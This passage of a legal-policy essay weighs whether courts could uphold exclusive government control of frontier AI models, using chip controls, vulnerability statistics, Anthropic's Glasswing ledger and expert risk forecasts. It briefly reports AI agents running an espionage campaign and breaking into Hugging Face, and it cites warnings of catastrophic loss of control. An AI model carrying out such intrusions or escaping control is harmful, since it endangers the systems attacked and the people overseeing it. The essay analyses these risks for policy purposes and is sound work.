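They also got around the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the US response. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected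 the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Even if this forecast about one company comes true, the overall lag might grow by much less, because Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish models.

A court could reasonably find chip controls suitable on this record. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's data retention rules passed the suitability step although criminals could get around them, and a measure that only slows a rival still advances the aim. But the comparison makes necessity harder to prove for a government that wants exclusive control. Chip controls fall mainly on foreign developers and the companies that sell to them, while domestic laboratories and their customers keep their models. If chip controls already delay a rival by several months, the government has to show what a domestic monopoly would add.

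### Recorded misuse

Developers publish reports about the misuse they detect. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that does cyber work for the US government, describes three intrusions in which AI did most of the work. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

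Exclusive control would have affected each of these cases differently. The spies in the first case would have lost the service they were using if the sole holder had kept the model to itself. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a developer's own testing, and a sole holder would also have to test its models. The rule would have stopped the third case only if the attackers relied on an American model.

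These reports cannot show how common misuse is. A developer sees only what happens on its own service and misses any attacker who looks like an ordinary customer. It also decides what to publish, and may want to hide an embarrassing failure or to advertise its vigilance and the power of its model. When someone runs an open model on their own hardware, no developer sees what they do with it. Most reported misuse could therefore involve closed models even if open models caused more harm.

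The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps an official list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but the list does not record whether the attackers used AI.

### Why a low share of exploited flaws settles little

Vulnerability counts are the best-known evidence that AI has so far done less damage than people feared. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks attacks, counted 93,450 software flaws published in 2026 by early November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By the middle of the month the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

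When the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share exploited holds steady, attackers exploit about twice as many flaws. At 1.4 percent, that is about 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. The steady share therefore does not show that the danger stayed the same, but it is evidence against the idea that attackers can now turn every new flaw into an attack.

The share can also stay low for reasons unrelated to attackers. When a company uses AI to search its own software and fixes a thousand minor bugs, each may enter the records as an unexploited flaw. Flaws that attackers find and keep secret do not enter the records until someone else notices them. Epoch AI makes this point about its own analysis of severe flaws, which covers only publicly disclosed ones.

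Some flaws can also do far more damage than others. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026) describes PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the widely used PHP software. Attackers combined them with other flaws to take over firewalls, and in some cases then wiped servers. A count of flaws treats this pair the same as two bugs in an obscure program.

The main difficulty is that nobody has observed unrestricted access to the best models. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. On 30 October Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it because of a run of critical flaws and reported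 hacks that people were calling "Black October".

Even a calm autumn would have been hard to interpret, because defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview and its successor to look for flaws before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Calm could have meant that the capability was less dangerous than people had feared, or that the head start had worked. A leak in April would have given defenders no head start. October's rise in attacks is also ambiguous, because it does not show which model the attackers used, if they used one at all.

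These figures also cover only software. They would be almost useless to a court considering a pathogen model, because a single success could matter more than any rate.

### What defenders gain by going first

The best example of a successful head start is Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports Mozilla's figures, which show that it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

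Early access was only one cause. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits much better techniques for steering the models and filtering their results. Mozilla's full-time security team could also drop other work to write the fixes, while many open-source projects have only a few volunteers.

### The Glasswing ledger

The experience of those projects is visible in a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026). It tracks the flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software, work that critics usually discuss under the name of Project Glasswing. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

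| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Some flaws went straight to maintainers without outside review, so not every flaw went through every stage. Maintainers have become faster at fixing flaws. In May they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to dashboard figures quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). By November they had fixed 12 percent of a much larger number.

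That is still slow compared with the lag between closed and open models. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the other 4,458 they had been told about. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unreviewed reports are mistaken and others concern bugs that hardly matter.

VulnCheck's review is much harsher. It finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, just 15 more than in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the ledger hides a flaw's project and type until its disclosure period ends, so recent fixes may take time to appear there. This may partly explain the difference from 629. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the programme look worse than it is, because most of those flaws had not been reported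 to maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, about 4 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers have been fixed.

The criticism of the reports' quality is more persuasive. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94 percent is higher partly because it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

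VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Garrity thinks this suggests the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

A court weighing the burden of a restriction can look at which step holds up the work. Poireault reports that when Anthropic launched a scanning tool for maintainers in October, it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Limiting the model to a few skilled finders may therefore be less of a burden than it seems, since more finders would mostly add to the findings waiting to be validated. The burden is greater if the restriction also keeps the model from maintainers, who could use it to check reports and write fixes.

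### What people lose when access narrows

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. Other defenders had to wait until late August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to its successor, along with a $35 million fund for open-source security. With earlier access, a hospital or a small software company could have spent those four months fixing its own systems, though nobody knows how many would have done so.

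People can use open models without approval, which can matter in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since a tool that helps a technology company may be of little use to a hospital without the staff to run it.

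AISI says that certain kinds of safety research require access to model weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. Exclusive control of the weights would limit that research to the holder, which has the least interest in publishing unfavorable findings about its model.

AISI notes that an organisation can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will alter or withdraw it. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June had no such protection. If a government also banned open models, businesses that feared another shutdown would lose their obvious fallback.

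### What a few months are worth

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, which include the United States, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit these capabilities to well-meaning users. If that was their view, a developer could cite it in court to challenge a US order for exclusive control over hacking tools. Judges would want to know how the order could achieve what the government's own experts thought impossible.

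The government's best answer would be to claim only that the rule will delay attackers by about five months while defenders repair the most exposed systems. The lag figures support that claim, but they contradict the broader claim that the rule will keep the capability out of attackers' hands. Mozilla's experience suggests that a delay of that length can justify a heavy burden when a capable team uses it. A cautious court might uphold the rule on the narrower claim even though it would strike it down on the broader one.

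The head start helps only if it is used to get fixes installed, and much of the internet cannot move as fast as Mozilla. ThreatRoundup reports that of 38 recent notices from network equipment makers about flaws on CISA's list, 33 concerned software the makers had taken from elsewhere, such as PHP. After PHP publishes a fix, each manufacturer still has to rebuild its own product before customers are safe. During that time, as the Firefox experiment showed, an open model can turn the published fix into an attack. Without a plan for getting fixes installed, a government would have trouble showing that its head start protected anyone.

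A permanent rule could give defenders a new head start with every generation of models, but it would also keep developers excluded after open models had caught up with the capability that justified the rule. An order that lapsed once a comparable open model appeared would avoid prolonging the exclusion.

A staged release might be less restrictive still. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai announced a two-week delay and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is very little time to work through a backlog of thousands of flaws, but a regulator could require three or six months. Defenders would get most of the head start that exclusive control offers, more of them could take part, and everyone else would know when they would get access. To defend exclusive control over hacking tools, the government would have to explain why a fixed delay was not enough.

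That explanation would be easier to give for pathogens. A software company can release a finished fix within days, whereas vaccines and better DNA screening may take years to put in place. A delay of a few months would then end long before the defences were ready, so a government could argue for a much longer restriction. But it would also have to show that the restriction could last that long, and it could not do so with the published lag figures, which cover hacking and general ability.

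## Expert surveys and forecasts: estimates of risks that have not happened

No one is known to have started an epidemic with help from an AI model, so a government that wants to confine a pathogen model has no past cases to show a court. Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model, but not how many will try to cause an epidemic or how often they will succeed, so the government has to rely on predictions for both. Judges vary widely in how far they defer to officials' predictions, so both sides have reason to look for forecasts from outside experts.

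### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey of its kind at the time. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and 59 percent knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

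They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a stated capability by early 2026, and for scenarios with safeguards in place. These were the median expert's answers:

| What the experts assumed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
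| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with a package of safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent should be compared with 1.25 percent, not 1.5 percent, because the experts considered the safeguards only in the influenza scenarios.

The institute's full package has three safeguards. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, the law would require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders, and developers of frontier models would have to keep the weights closed. The institute's key findings list only the first two. Because the 0.4 percent estimate assumes closed weights, a developer that publishes its weights cannot cite it to show that the release is safe. The package does not limit how many companies may offer a model, so a developer with closed weights can cite the estimate to argue against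 exclusive control.

The closed-weights condition is also hard for one country to meet, because a US law would not bind the Chinese developers who publish their weights. Exclusive control under US law would be limited in the same way.

### How much exclusive control would have to add

In the influenza scenario, AI raises the yearly risk by 0.95 percentage points, and the package removes 0.85 points of that increase, or about nine-tenths. If exclusive control came with the same DNA screening and brought the risk back to 0.3 percent, it would lower the risk by only 0.1 points more than the package.

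How much of that 0.1 the government has to prove depends on the version of the necessity test. The strict version requires only that exclusive control leave less risk than 0.4 percent. Under Bilchitz's looser version, the reduction also has to exceed the extra risk that the court will tolerate, which the last column assumes is 0.05 points:

| Yearly risk under exclusive control | Extra reduction | Strict test | With a tolerance of 0.05 points |
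|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | None | Fails | Fails |
| 0.37% | 0.03 points | Passes | Fails |
| 0.33% | 0.07 points | Passes | Passes |
| 0.30% | 0.10 points | Passes | Passes |

With that tolerance, exclusive control has to remove more than half of the extra risk that the package leaves, even after counting any new danger from the holder itself.

A tenth of a percentage point of annual risk amounts to 100 expected deaths a year if the typical epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 10,000 a year if it kills ten million. The experts forecast only whether an epidemic would pass 100,000 deaths, so a court would need separate evidence on its likely size before it could sensibly decide how much risk to tolerate.

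The 0.1 points may also understate what exclusive control could do. The 0.3 percent baseline already includes whatever danger the experts expected from AI in 2028, so the risk without AI could be lower. DNA screening stops some attackers who never use AI. If screening lowered the risk they pose from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, AI would account for half of the remaining 0.4 percent, and exclusive control could remove up to 0.2 points. The survey had only 46 experts, so replacing a few of them might have moved the medians by as much as 0.1 points.

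These forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they estimate the risk if something else is true. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* why such forecasts do not measure cause and effect. If forecasters expect a bad economy after one party wins an election, they may think the party will harm the economy, or that it will win because the economy is already bad. Similarly, an expert who imagines a world with mandatory DNA screening may also imagine governments that prepare better for epidemics in general, and part of the 0.85-point drop could come from that preparation. To reduce this problem, the institute could ask experts to hold everything else fixed and to estimate the risk under exclusive control in the same survey.

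### When the forecasts met the evidence

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the yearly risk for 2028 should then have been about 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

A later survey by the same institute casts doubt on that conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of novices to finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent to finish with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at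 8 and 16 percent, although the groups were small.

The 77 respondents also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median was again 0.3 percent. They answered months after o3 had matched the virologists. If the earlier experts had been right about what that test meant, the median might have been closer to 1.5 percent. The comparison is rough, because the later group had a different mix of people and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, a court should not assume that the risk is now 1.5 percent just because AI passed the test.

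Of the 65 people who answered a second time after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The change was small partly because the question included accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with a novice's skill.

### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

The virology result is one of several that came earlier than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. AI reached 94 percent by September. In a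 December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

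A court should therefore be sceptical when a developer argues that a dangerous capability is many years away. But it should not apply the same correction to every estimate of harm. A capability causes an epidemic only if someone gets access to it, wants to use it that way, succeeds in the laboratory and releases something that spreads. Forecasters can expect the capability later than it arrives and still overestimate the chance of another step, as they did with novices in the Active Site trial. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or economic output by now.

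Superforecasters were the most accurate group in forecasting the laboratory trial but among the least accurate on AI progress. A judge who wanted to give one group of forecasters more weight would therefore have to look at its record on the kind of question in the case.

### Forecasts of cyber harm and loss of control

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a broader survey from May and June 2026, with separate estimates of harm under slow and rapid AI progress. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid, and 2 percent without either assumption.

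A court can use this to correct for underestimated progress without changing the experts' views on harm. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible. A 2 percent risk then corresponds to a one in four chance of rapid progress. If Todd's findings persuaded a judge to raise that chance to one in two, the risk would rise to 3 percent. But AI beating forecasts on benchmarks does not prove that progress is "rapid" in the survey's sense, which requires AI to equal or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

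For cybercrime, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 under slow AI progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The $24 billion difference would be weak support for confining a model that finds software flaws, because many respondents expected deception to drive the losses, through faked videos and personalised messages that criminals can produce without an advanced hacking model.

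Individual experts sometimes give much more alarming warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A court should take the warning seriously because of Christiano's expertise, but "meaningful" could mean a probability of 1 percent or 30 percent. The warning supports limits on training dangerous systems more than it supports giving one holder exclusive control of them, since that holder could also lose control of its model.

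The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median forecast of 6 percent for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general test by July, but Alexander reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Anthropic and OpenAI made all four models, and any restriction that relied on the results would affect both companies.

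Forecasts can also help a developer who challenges exclusive control. The median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected more democracies to become authoritarian pointed to stronger tools for surveillance and repression. At the balancing step, the developer could argue that giving one holder the strongest tools would make such a change more likely, although the survey did not measure that effect.

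### How a tribunal could use a forecast

Forecasters can disagree enormously even when a survey reports one median. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the expected deaths per year are 5 at the lower figure and 1,000 at the higher one. The court should repeat the necessity test with both. The disagreement does not matter if exclusive control fails both times, but if it passes with one figure and fails with the other, the burden of proof may decide the case.

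The estimate also depends on how the forecasts are combined. If 99 experts say 0.3 percent and one says 30 percent, the median is 0.3 percent but the average is about 0.6 percent. Using the median keeps one eccentric answer from swaying the court, but it also disregards the estimate of an expert who may have noticed something the others missed. Judges could ask that expert to explain the estimate and let the others respond.

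Who answers the survey can also affect the result. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are probably more worried about AI than the average biologist, while a panel picked by a developer might be less worried. A tribunal could let each side nominate some of the experts and have everyone record an estimate before seeing anyone else's. In the second round of the Active Site survey, forecasters saw both the trial results and each other's answers, and their estimates moved much closer together. Both the evidence and conformity may have contributed to that agreement.

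A survey's question also has to fit the legal issue. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A legislature might reasonably consider that opinion, but a judge cannot learn from it how much danger would remain if only vetted users had access.

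Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens is a poor way to check these forecasts. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is about 97 percent if the true yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and still about 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent. It would take roughly 90 years without an epidemic for the record to favour the lower figure by three to one.

Review dates should therefore depend on predictions that people can check sooner. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks if researchers repeated the Active Site trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They also said that if 25 percent finished with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A restriction could lapse on a fixed date unless a new trial large enough to detect such a difference had found one.

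These predictions need careful wording. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The deadline is clear, but lawyers could dispute what "AI-enabled" and "significant" mean. The institute's 2026 survey also asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count because the models had already been released.

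*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. These could help investigators after an attack, but they are less useful for reviewing a restriction meant to prevent one.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little also has risks. Governments that wait might miss the chance to prevent a disaster, while those that act too early might impose a costly rule that protects nobody.

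Rishi Bommasani, who worked with Kapoor on marginal risk, has joined other researchers in calling for evidence-based AI policy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which he co-wrote, argues that showing a model increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a reliable way to test that account. It found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Active Site's trial has since met part of this standard, but not all of it. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) announced a paper on how far biosecurity tests still are from measuring real-world risk.

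These positions conflict less over light measures than over heavy ones. Required testing and incident reports cost relatively little and produce the evidence that Bommasani wants, so a government can justify them while the danger is uncertain. Exclusive control is much harder to justify on a forecast alone. If the forecast is wrong, the excluded laboratories may have lost their staff and funding before anyone finds out. Exclusive control could also slow the research needed to correct the mistake, because outsiders would need the holder's permission to run trials with the model. A government could reduce that problem by requiring the holder to give independent researchers supervised access and let them publish their results, except for details that would help an attacker.
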